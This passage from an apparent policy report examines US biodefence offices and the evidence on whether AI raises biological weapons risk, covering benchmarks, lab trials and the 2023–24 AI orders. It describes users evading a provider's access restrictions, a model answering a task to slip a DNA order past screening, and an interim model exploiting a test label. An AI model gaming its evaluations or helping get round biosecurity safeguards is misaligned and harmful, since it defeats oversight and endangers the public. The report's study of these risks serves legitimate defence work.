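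The NSC biodefence directorate kept responsibility for international biosecurity. Panjabi told Goodman that he was responsible for global biosecurity at the NSC while OPPR concentrated on domestic threats, and that the two offices worked closely together.

NIH, the government's main funder of medical research, kept a list of committees its staff attended, which shows the kind of work the directorate did in 2023. One group prepared the American position on whether the world should destroy its last stocks of smallpox virus. Another considered whether to take three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mostly infect livestock, off the list of germs that laboratories need federal permission to hold. A third worked on a strategy for managing the government's own high-containment laboratories. NIH staff also attended classified meetings on biological weapons, including those of a group drafting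 a secret research agenda for medicines against unknown threats.

The administration chose how to divide domestic from global responsibilities, and its division differed from the one Congress made in the 2022 law, which also has the OPPR director advise on international cooperation. On its White House web page, OPPR claimed a role in "domestic and global" threats, and it set up the Bio-5 Alliance, a partnership with allies and industry to protect supplies of important drugs.

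Both offices also had a claim to lead the national biodefence strategy. In 2016 Congress told four departments (defence, health, homeland security and agriculture) to write it together, as the Heritage Foundation describes. Biden's October 2022 memorandum put the NSC in charge of carrying it out, but two months later the OPPR law required the new director to provide "leadership" on the same strategy, in consultation with the health secretary.

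The overlap seems to have caused little trouble, probably because Friedrichs had just come from the directorate and knew the people there. Outsiders had more difficulty telling who was in charge. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Congressional Hearing Handbook* (2024) suggested that Congress call national security advisers, OPPR directors and NSC senior directors for a hearing on White House leadership of biodefence.

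It also matters which office handles a question, because the NSC and OPPR work under different rules. Panjabi said the NSC has a strong process for reaching decisions, and its staff can use a separate computer system sometimes needed for government business. Outsiders could request OPPR's records, but the law on presidential records shields the NSC's. Senator Patty Murray, who co-wrote the OPPR law, said lawmakers meant the office to answer to them. If the NSC handled a dispute over an AI model's biological abilities, the participants could discuss classified intelligence more easily, but the public would be less likely to learn how they settled it.

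### Who could do what about bird flu in 2024

In February 2024, dairy farmers in northern Texas noticed that some of their cows had stopped giving milk. On March 25 the Agriculture Department announced that the cause was H5N1 bird flu, which scientists had never documented in cattle. A week later, the CDC confirmed a human infection.

Three federal agencies had responsibilities on the same farm. According to the lawmakers' *Letter to administration on bird flu* (Representative Larson's office, 2025), the Agriculture Department monitors cattle and poultry, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors milk, and the CDC monitors human cases. The journalist Maryn McKenna points out in FERN's *Maryn McKenna talks bird flu, Covid, and cycles of ‘panic and neglect’* that agencies can't simply act in each other's jurisdictions. The CDC and the Agriculture Department also have different ideas about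 how to control a disease and different legal grounds for doing it.

OPPR's main contribution was a conference call that Friedrichs hosted daily at first, then three times a week, and weekly by the end of Biden's term. The Agriculture Department, the CDC, the FDA, ASPR, NIH and the health secretary's office took part. Friedrichs told Goodman that the calls gave everyone "a shared set of facts" and an understanding of why officials had made each decision. This was useful because departments had contradicted one another in the 2020 reports on masks and gowns. OPPR also gathered experts on vaccines, supply chains and public communication who could act fast if the virus began to spread between people, and it wrote a playbook for biological emergencies.

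Senators still doubted that the agencies were cooperating. NOTUS's *The Biden Administration Promises It's Working Together on the Bird Flu* quotes Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, complaining about departments that "operate in silos". In her May 20 *Letter to Office of Pandemic Preparedness re Avian Flu and Dairy Cows* (2024), Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, asked Friedrichs, among other things, whether OPPR had given the agencies any guidance on streamlining their response. By then, eight weeks into the outbreak, 36 herds in nine states had confirmed cases.

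Other people had authority over the decisions that could have slowed the virus. Farmers move cattle long distances for calving, rearing and milking, so testing before those journeys was an obvious step. Only the Agriculture Department could require it, and its order took effect on April 29. By then, according to KFF Health News' *How America Lost Control of the Bird Flu*, the outbreak had reached eight more states. The department announced nationwide milk testing in December, and researchers said it should have done so months earlier. A department adviser replied that the agency had worked "swiftly and diligently" since March.

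Health officials had even less control on the farms, because they depended on the owners to let them in. In Weld County, Colorado, 38 dairies had active outbreaks, according to a county email that KFF Health News obtained. Nine had refused to have their workers monitored, and three had not responded. The CDC had more control over its own advice and resources. It chose not to recommend the available vaccines for farmworkers. Until December, only the CDC and public health laboratories could run the bird flu tests, although commercial laboratories had been asking to do so since April.

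The money also came through the departments. By late 2024 the Agriculture Department had put more than $2.1 billion into compensating farmers and controlling the virus. In January 2025 the health department announced another $306 million, including nearly $183 million through ASPR and $111 million through the CDC, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA 2025). That was about 45 times what OPPR thought it needed for all its work. Goodman writes that OPPR itself "spent $2.8 billion" on compensation and milk testing, but OPPR had no budget, so the money must have come from the departments, perhaps with OPPR helping to decide how they used it.

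Think Global Health credits OPPR with leading the domestic response to bird flu. KFF Health News, which interviewed nearly 70 people, concludes that the agriculture agencies led it. Both can be right if OPPR led the meetings and the Agriculture Department made the decisions that affected farms. To get testing a month earlier, Friedrichs would have had to persuade the agriculture secretary or ask Biden to overrule him. By the end of the year, at least 875 herds in 16 states had tested positive. Many farmers refused to test at all, so it is hard to say how many there would have been without the calls or with a more powerful coordinator.

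### What the departments can do

Most biodefence powers apply to physical things, such as germs, herds, drugs and shipments, or to people suspected of crimes. Congress wrote few of them with software in mind, so on questions about AI models the departments mostly provide knowledge and money and seldom issue orders. The table shows their standing functions, though reorganizations since 2025 have changed some of the units.

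| Department or agency | Main biodefence post or unit | Legal or practical power | What it can add to a question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health: ASPR | Assistant secretary for preparedness and response | Runs the national stockpile and advises the health secretary in emergencies | Whether hospitals and supplies could cope with a given attack |
| Health: BARDA | Office within ASPR for developing medical products | Signs contracts with drug and vaccine makers | How long a treatment for a new germ would take |
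| Health: CDC | Director, plus specialist laboratories | Investigates outbreaks with the states and inspects laboratories that hold listed germs | How known germs spread, and how laboratories go wrong |
| Health: NIH | Its infectious-disease institute, NIAID | Funds research and sets conditions on grants | Which experiments and data are useful, dangerous or both |
| Defence | Chemical and Biological Defense Program | Pays for detectors, vaccines and protective equipment for troops | How germs and toxins behave as weapons |
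| Homeland Security | Science and Technology Directorate | Assesses threats, which can open the way to special vaccine purchases | How an attack might unfold, and whether anyone would detect it |
| State | Arms control and global health officials | Negotiates with other governments | What other countries are building, and what limits they might accept |
| Energy | National laboratories | Funds the laboratories and directs their work | Supercomputers, secure sites and biologists with security clearances |
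| Commerce | NIST, including CAISI, and the Bureau of Industry and Security | Publishes voluntary standards and licenses sensitive exports | Tests of what models can do |
| Justice: FBI | Specialists in weapons of mass destruction | Investigates biological crimes | How real suspects plan, and where they fail |
| Agriculture | Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service | Restricts animal movements, orders tests and compensates farmers | Dangers to livestock and crops |
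| Intelligence agencies | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Collects and analyses secret information | Who wants a biological weapon, and what they lack |

The health department has the widest range of powers. Its secretary can declare a public health emergency at their own discretion. Secretary Kennedy declared one for Florida and Alabama in October 2026 after Hurricane Isaias (HHS, 2026). A declaration can release money from an emergency fund, but Sekar found that the fund held only $56,500 in July 2023.

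ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) describes the longer process for spending on vaccines and drugs. Suppose officials worry that somebody could redesign a flu virus with AI. The Department of Homeland Security would work with the intelligence agencies to assess who might use it. Human and animal health specialists would consider how a similar virus could emerge naturally, and the PHEMCE committee would estimate whether it could cause a public health emergency. If the danger looked great enough, the virus would become one of PHEMCE's "priority threats".

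NIH would then support the early science, and BARDA would pay companies to turn a promising result into a product. The FDA would judge whether the product was safe and effective, the CDC would plan how to distribute it, and the national stockpile might store some.

PHEMCE estimates that preparing properly for every priority threat would cost $66.9 billion over five years, and that funding at the 2026 level would fall $33.5 billion short. The estimate comes from agencies that would receive the money, so it may be too high. Even if the shortfall were half that size, money for a vaccine against a hypothetical AI-designed virus would have to come from work on a disease that already exists.

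Outside scientists can formally advise the health department on such choices through the National Biodefense Science Board. The board has 13 members from universities, industry, medicine and public health, and part of its job is to consider how advances in biotechnology may affect national security. The department was seeking applicants in October 2026, according to ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026).

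NIH and the CDC have more direct influence over laboratories. A university that breaks the conditions of an NIH grant risks losing the money, which few universities can afford. NIH has much less leverage over private companies that take no federal money. The CDC and the Agriculture Department jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, but its list covers only known dangers, so a newly designed organism may not match anything on it.

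The homeland security department has a similar problem with detection, because a sensor that recognizes particular germs may miss an unfamiliar one. *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say* (Graham, 2026) reports that, according to officials in the department's Science and Technology Directorate, emerging technologies are forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents. The department also influences spending, because its secretary decides which germs and toxins pose a "material threat" to the country. That finding is one of the steps that allow the health department to promise to buy a vaccine before a company has finished developing it. Without that promise, few companies would make a product whose only likely customer is the government.

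The Pentagon buys protection for its own forces, and it can pay for work on rare germs that few commercial laboratories study. Its scientists know things about weapons that a hospital doctor has no reason to learn, such as how well a germ survives in the air. This knowledge helps them judge AI answers. A model could correctly explain how to grow a bacterium but be badly wrong about how to spread it, and a reviewer who understood only the first part would overestimate the danger.

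Intelligence analysts can assess whether anyone is likely to attempt a biological attack. Biden's 2022 memorandum called for the director of national intelligence to lead a yearly assessment of the people, methods and delivery systems that could threaten the country. Such assessments matter for measuring uplift, the extra help an AI model gives an attacker, because a model is most dangerous when it supplies the step that a real group is missing. But the agencies that know what a group is missing usually can't tell an AI company, because doing so could expose the source, so testers without security clearances have to guess.

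The FBI learns about the same problem from individual cases. Federal law makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, so the FBI can step in before anyone falls ill. With a warrant, it can obtain a suspect's conversations with a chatbot, which health officials can't demand. But these cases are rare, and the evidence often stays secret until trial.

State Department officials represent the United States under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned biological weapons since 1975. The convention has no inspectors, so diplomats depend heavily on intelligence and on what other governments choose to reveal. US diplomats would also have to negotiate any international limits on what AI models may do with biology. A rule that applied only to American companies would do little about a capable model that anyone could download from abroad.

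The Department of Energy has a role in biodefence. Its work in biology grew out of research on how radiation affects the body, and in the 1980s it helped start the Human Genome Project. Several of its laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, now have biologists, supercomputers and facilities for classified work at the same site. The department has no general authority over civilian biology or AI companies, but it is one of the few organizations that could examine an AI model's most dangerous answers without spreading them.

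The Commerce Department has the closest working contact with AI companies. NIST, its standards institute, cannot require anyone to adopt a standard, which is partly why firms talk to it. Frontier model testing by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is also voluntary. Most of the government's experts on dangerous germs work outside the department, so CAISI needs their help to decide which biological questions to include in a test. The department's strongest legal power belongs to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which requires licences to export certain pathogens and laboratory equipment.

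## How strong is the evidence that AI raises biological risk?

AI models now answer hard questions about laboratory biology better than nearly all the specialists who have taken the same tests. The evidence that they help people do the laboratory work is much weaker. The largest trial with beginners found no clear benefit, but it used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a large benefit. No public evidence shows that anyone has made a biological weapon with AI's help. The misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed don't show this either, because the users' intentions are unclear.

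### Tests against experts

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It has 322 questions, mostly about experiments that have gone wrong. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and offers four to ten statements. To get any credit, a person or model has to pick every true statement and no false ones. This scoring partly explains why expert virologists averaged only 22.1 percent, even with internet access and questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent in 2025 and beat 94 percent of the experts, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

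Virology scores have kept rising. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it scored 52 percent, higher than any of the experts. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 57.8 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached about 61 percent in November. Progress across biology as a whole has been less even. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes" compared with earlier models, and no distinct jump. The model did slightly better on questions about dangerous human pathogens and worse on molecular biology and very specialized knowledge.

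These tests have a limit, which a speaker points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. The virology test covers only a single question-and-answer exchange, in which an expert has already chosen the relevant facts and described them in technical language. A beginner with a dish of dying cells may not know which facts matter and may not notice that an answer is wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, adds that many existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

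SecureBio also gives models longer tasks, such as rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6 Astra without safeguards recovered 83 percent of the original tools' performance, compared with 69 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another task is to get a dangerous DNA order past screening software. The same version of GPT-6 Astra gave the first answer to receive full marks from SecureBio, although its experts weren't sure the approach would be practical. These results are more worrying than the quiz scores because the model does several steps of the work itself. However, the tasks were done entirely on a computer and didn't require anyone to make anything physical.

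### When the companies decided their models were dangerous

AI companies set capability thresholds in advance, and a model that reaches one is supposed to get stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for biology. A model is "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats, and "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a person.

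OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports four tests for the High threshold and compares the model's score on each with a strong expert score.

| What the test covers | Expert score used as the mark | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that went wrong | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors planted in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
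| Know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors planted in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four as passes, but the third depends entirely on treating refusals as correct answers. That test has only 60 questions, and counting 16 refusals as correct raises the score from 63.3 to 90 percent. The adjustment is reasonable because a model that refuses may well know the answer, and a user might find a way around the refusal. But 90 percent is an upper bound, since some of those 16 answers would presumably have been wrong.

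GPT-6 Astra fell short of the mark on all four tests for the Critical threshold. Only one score was arguably close, a 0.53 against a mark of 0.60 on whether engineered virus shells would assemble. On predicting how mutations change a human protein, it scored 0.40 against 0.60. OpenAI set the marks on its three new tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it says the marks were difficult to choose. It also retired an older test after finding that some interim versions of the model had worked out a hidden feature of the questions from a label left in the testing software.

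Anthropic acted on its threshold first, releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices. OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards by June as its models approached the High threshold, and in July it first treated a product, ChatGPT agent, as High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November 2026 models were still rated High in biology. The same rating therefore covers sixteen months of fast progress, so an official who hears only that a model is "High" learns little about how it compares with last year's.

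Both companies describe these decisions as precautions. OpenAI notes that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that the company can no longer give that assurance for its current models. Anthropic now treats the production of novel chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat in its risk reporting. Crossing a threshold usually means that a company is no longer confident the model is safe without extra protection, which is weaker than having shown that the model is dangerous.

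### Trials with and without AI

In an early test that RAND published in 2024, attack plans written with a chatbot's help were not significantly more workable than plans written without it.

More recent trials on computers have found large effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet on eight sets of problems related to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (margin of error 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices apparently made the results worse.

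The laboratory results look very different. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' biological safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to work out how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. They received instruction only in safety and the use of AI. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

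Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed that core sequence, a difference far too small to mean anything. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The gap in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session.

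This result leaves open whether AI helps. The researchers had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both findings suggest that AI helped somewhat, but they deserve less weight than the main comparison because the researchers chose these analyses after seeing how few people had finished.

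The participants' experience helps explain why the models' knowledge didn't carry over to lab work. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Over the weeks, participants using AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

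Some of the work in the trial also proved easier than commonly assumed. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which was thought to require skills that people learn only from a mentor. Five beginners completed the whole core sequence with search engines and videos. However, they had a fully equipped laboratory with every ingredient in stock, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks and separated them from one another. Nobody had to find a supplier, set up a laboratory in secret or work with anything dangerous.

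The models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, and people have become better at using them. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the study's funders, advised on its design, and had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers registered their plan before they started, which should limit worry about the Forum's influence.

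The evidence is thinner still for trained scientists. Anthropic ran a written planning exercise in 2026 for biologists with doctorates. Those using its Claude Mythos Preview model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those using only the internet, though no plan was fully workable. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, based on its own scientists' conversations with the model, but adds that the model still needed human judgment. There seems to be no published laboratory trial with experts, which is a serious gap because people with laboratory skills can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, and may be the first to gain a dangerous amount of help.

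### Results from biological AI tools

In March 2025 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a report on specialized biological AI tools. The committee concluded that existing tools could design relatively simple things, such as toxins, and might help modify a known pathogen, but that none could design a new virus from scratch. A large part of the reason was a shortage of good data, since nobody has systematically measured what makes viruses spread or cause disease. The committee stressed that any design would still have to be made and tested in a laboratory, and that the same tools could speed up vaccine development and outbreak detection.

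Two later studies tested parts of that assessment. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that they had used freely available AI tools to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins on a computer. Synthesis screening software missed many of the corresponding DNA sequences. The researchers worked with the software's makers to fix the problem before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

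This study is good evidence that AI can weaken a safeguard and that the people who run it can repair much of the damage if someone warns them. It doesn't show that the altered proteins were dangerous, because the team didn't make any of them, and the changes that disguise a toxin may also stop it from working.

The other study did involve living things. Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. Of about 300 designs they tried to build, 16 produced working viruses, and a mixture of these overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural version. The team released the results in September 2025, and *Science* published them in August 2026.

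The National Academies' conclusion about new viruses was fair when the committee wrote it, but it looks less secure after this. Still, the researchers had the advantage of starting with one of the best-understood viruses in biology, whose genome has roughly 5,400 letters, compared with about 30,000 for a coronavirus. Most designs failed, and it took skilled people and a laboratory to find the ones that worked. The researchers had also kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The result shows that AI can write a working viral genome when it has a good template and plenty of data, but not how soon anyone could do the same for a virus that infects people.

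### Reports of real misuse

Almost all of this evidence comes from planned tests. The main exception is five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. The company believes that no other private firm had previously shared evidence of this kind publicly. All five cases involved people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and they had disguised their location to get access.

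The first case began when a safety filter blocked a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease, spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was planned for a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that sold dozens of life scientists covert access to its models. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and soon rebuilt the service to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

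The second case involved the bird flu researcher Panjabi mentions, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. But the filters on Anthropic's stronger models kept the work on its weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical.

In the third case, a customer of another reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application on poxviruses, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The filters did not stop this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The remaining two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the filters mostly let those requests through too. One researcher was looking for painkillers, among other things, but the collection he or she was building also included paralysing compounds. The other was redesigning toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the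 toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

How alarming these cases are depends on what the scientists were trying to do, which Anthropic doesn't claim to know. It presents the cases as evidence that institutions linked to "state actors of concern" want American models for sensitive research, and explicitly not as evidence that an attack is near. It searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes a stronger reaction from Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before their release and called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work.

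Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and many of the technical details to protect people who may have done nothing wrong. The users' secrecy about their locations and the names of toxins is suspicious, but a scientist in a country without legal access to Claude would have to hide their location even to study a vaccine. The cases are much better evidence about access than about weapons. They show that determined users can get around a company's restrictions, and that a filter built to stop novices from making known weapons does little to stop experts working on something new.

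### What an attacker would still need

Sceptics point to the many failures in the history of biological weapons. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and it tried repeatedly to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax. Those attacks killed nobody, and the cult turned to nerve gas. The Soviet programme made working weapons, but it employed thousands of researchers. An attacker has to obtain or build the organism, grow enough of it without losing what makes it dangerous, and find a way to spread it. They also have to test the weapon, because an untested one may not work, and testing is slow and hard to hide.

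Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, who have studied past weapons programmes, doubted in 2025 that AI would lead to a biological arms race in the near term. Governments are best able to overcome the obstacles to developing biological weapons, and they could do much of that work without AI.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND took the opposite view in 2025. They argued that AI companies rely too heavily on the idea that laboratory skill can't be written down, since people have often learned difficult technical tasks from written instructions. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports both views. Unskilled people succeeded at some tasks without a teacher, as Brent and McKelvey would expect, but over 90 percent failed to complete the core sequence in a well-stocked laboratory.

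The 2001 anthrax letters are harder for sceptics to dismiss. The FBI concluded that one scientist at an Army laboratory had sent them. He already had the skill, the material and a place to work, so a lack of know-how was not an obstacle. AI would matter most for people who have only some of what they need, and the published trials have barely studied them.

### Why a test score is not a probability

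*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's effort to move beyond asking "does the model know biology" to asking whether the model meaningfully expands people's ability to cause harm. Even with a perfect answer to the second question, an official wouldn't know how likely an attack is, because that also depends on how many people want to carry one out, whether they can get materials, whether the model refuses to help them, and whether somebody catches them first.

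A rise from 44 to 61 percent on the virology test doesn't measure how many people try to cause a pandemic or how likely each is to succeed, and the risk depends on both. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people in the world seriously try each year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly risk is about 0.2 percent. If AI doubles each person's chance, the risk rises to 0.4 percent. If it also makes the project look feasible enough that 40 people try, the risk is 0.8 percent. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers, partly because there have been so few serious attempts.

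The test scores also come from models with some or all of their protections removed, and ordinary users don't get those versions. The protections reduce risk more in some models than in others. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent of high-risk questions after its release, while the best models refused more than 90 percent. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filter switched off refused only about 2 percent of requests for help evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them.

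Even a small probability of a pandemic could justify a lot of spending, and officials can't wait for a real attack to get better data. But the uncertainty affects which measures make sense. Checking DNA orders and watching for outbreaks also help against attackers who don't use chatbots, so the case for them holds even if the sceptics are right about AI. Restricting what models will discuss is harder to justify because it helps only if AI adds to the danger.

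AI may help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as participants at the Livermore workshop expected, but defenses take time to deploy. Even if a model designed a promising vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to millions while the disease was spreading.

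## What did the AI orders of 2023 and 2024 ask of the biosecurity offices?

President Biden made biological risk a formal part of US AI policy through two documents. Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, gave several departments deadlines for studying the risk, tightening controls on synthetic DNA and collecting information from AI developers. A national security memorandum of October 24, 2024, known as NSM-25, divided up the testing of AI models. Most of the work went to OSTP, the White House science office, and to the departments of commerce, homeland security and energy. OPPR, the pandemic office, mainly received copies of reports written by others. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and replaced the memorandum in June 2026.

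### From promises to deadlines

Before the order, the government relied on voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies had made to Biden in 2023, which covered biological and chemical threats. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the homeland security department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, thought the companies meant well but said in FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* that they were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

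The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) first mentions biological weapons in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is very large, broadly trained, and either good at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health or easily modified to be. The first example of these tasks is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, presumably because someone might get around them.

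Section 4.4 of the order covers CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The table lists the section's tasks and three from nearby sections that also involve biology.

| Task | Responsible | Had to consult or work with | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers report on their most powerful models | Commerce secretary | State, defence, energy and intelligence chiefs, on which models to cover | January 28, 2024 | Mandatory survey in January 2024; rule proposed in September |
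| Start work on guidance and benchmarks for testing AI, including for biosecurity | Commerce secretary, through NIST | Energy and homeland security | July 26, 2024 | Draft guidelines on misuse published in July |
| Build tools to test models for biological and other threats | Energy secretary | AI companies, academics and outside evaluators, as appropriate | July 26, 2024 | Tools developed and used for nuclear tests |
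| Report to the president on AI and CBRN threats | Homeland security secretary | Energy, OSTP and outside experts | April 27, 2024 | Finished in late April, published in June |
| Hire the National Academies to study AI and biosecurity | Defence secretary | National security adviser and OSTP | February 27, 2024, for the contract | Contract reported on time; study published in March 2025 |
| Write a framework for screening DNA orders | OSTP director | State, defence, justice, commerce, health, energy, homeland security and intelligence chiefs | April 27, 2024 | Published in April 2024 |
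| Begin developing technical standards for screening with industry | Commerce secretary, through NIST | OSTP, state and health | April 27, 2024 | Begun by the deadline |
| Make grant recipients buy from companies that screen | Agencies that fund life-science research | National security adviser and OSTP, as coordinators | 180 days after the framework | Start set for 2025 |
| Plan stress tests of screening, then report every year | Homeland security secretary | Other agencies as needed | 180 days after the framework, for the plan | Initial plan by October 2024 |

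Most of these results come from the administration's own announcements. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive* (2024) states that agencies completed all of the more than one hundred tasks due in the first year on schedule. That may well be right, but some tasks were easy to complete. NIST, for instance, only had to "initiate an effort" to work with the DNA industry. The energy department had to build tools covering biological, chemical and nuclear threats, but a year later the White House mentioned only their use for nuclear security.

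The start date for the grant rule also seems to have slipped. In April 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions 180 Days Following President Biden's Landmark* (2024) said officials expected agencies to begin applying the rule 180 days after OSTP announced the framework, which would have been in October. By October, officials were promising that it would start in 2025.

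The National Academies also had to consider whether the government's own data could help train dangerous models. According to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the government owns or helps fund many of the main biological databases, including some of the largest collections of DNA sequences and protein structures. Officials could therefore restrict some of the training data without regulating an AI company, but vaccine researchers use the same data.

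### A lower threshold for biological models

The reporting requirement was the closest the order came to regulating AI companies. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and how they protected their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They also had to report the results of certain safety tests, including any that examined whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

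A developer had to report if training its model took more than 10^26 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

The order doesn't explain the difference, but Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* shows the likely reason. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, collected data on nearly a hundred biological models. The largest had used about 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the biological threshold but less than a hundredth of the general one. Under a single threshold of 10^26, developers would not have had to report any of these models to Commerce. A model trained only on proteins also uses all its computing on proteins, so it may be much better at designing them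 than one would expect from its size.

More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and the computing used to train such models was growing eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, their successors would have crossed it in about a year.

The rule had gaps, though. Epoch AI noticed that the word "primarily" might let a developer train a general model on every known protein sequence, about seven billion of them, without reporting it. If the model were trained with 10^25 operations, biological data would be a minority of its training material, and it would be below the general threshold. The largest biological model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, came from Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotech company, and an American reporting rule was unlikely to reach either. The developers of most biological models let anyone download the weights, so asking how they protect them makes little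 sense.

Commerce also made slower progress on biological models than on general ones. Its Bureau of Industry and Security sent its mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. That September, it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would require developers of general models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the bureau every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or computing clusters. It left models above the biological threshold for "a separate survey".

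More than ten months after Biden signed the order, there was still no permanent rule for the lower threshold, and it may not have led to any reports. The order had required Commerce to apply the threshold in the meantime, and the January survey may have reached some developers of biological models. But that survey was for companies working on potential dual-use foundation models, which by definition are trained on broad data and have many uses. A model trained only on proteins doesn't fit that definition well, which might explain why the bureau wanted to handle such models separately.

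### What the Department of Homeland Security concluded

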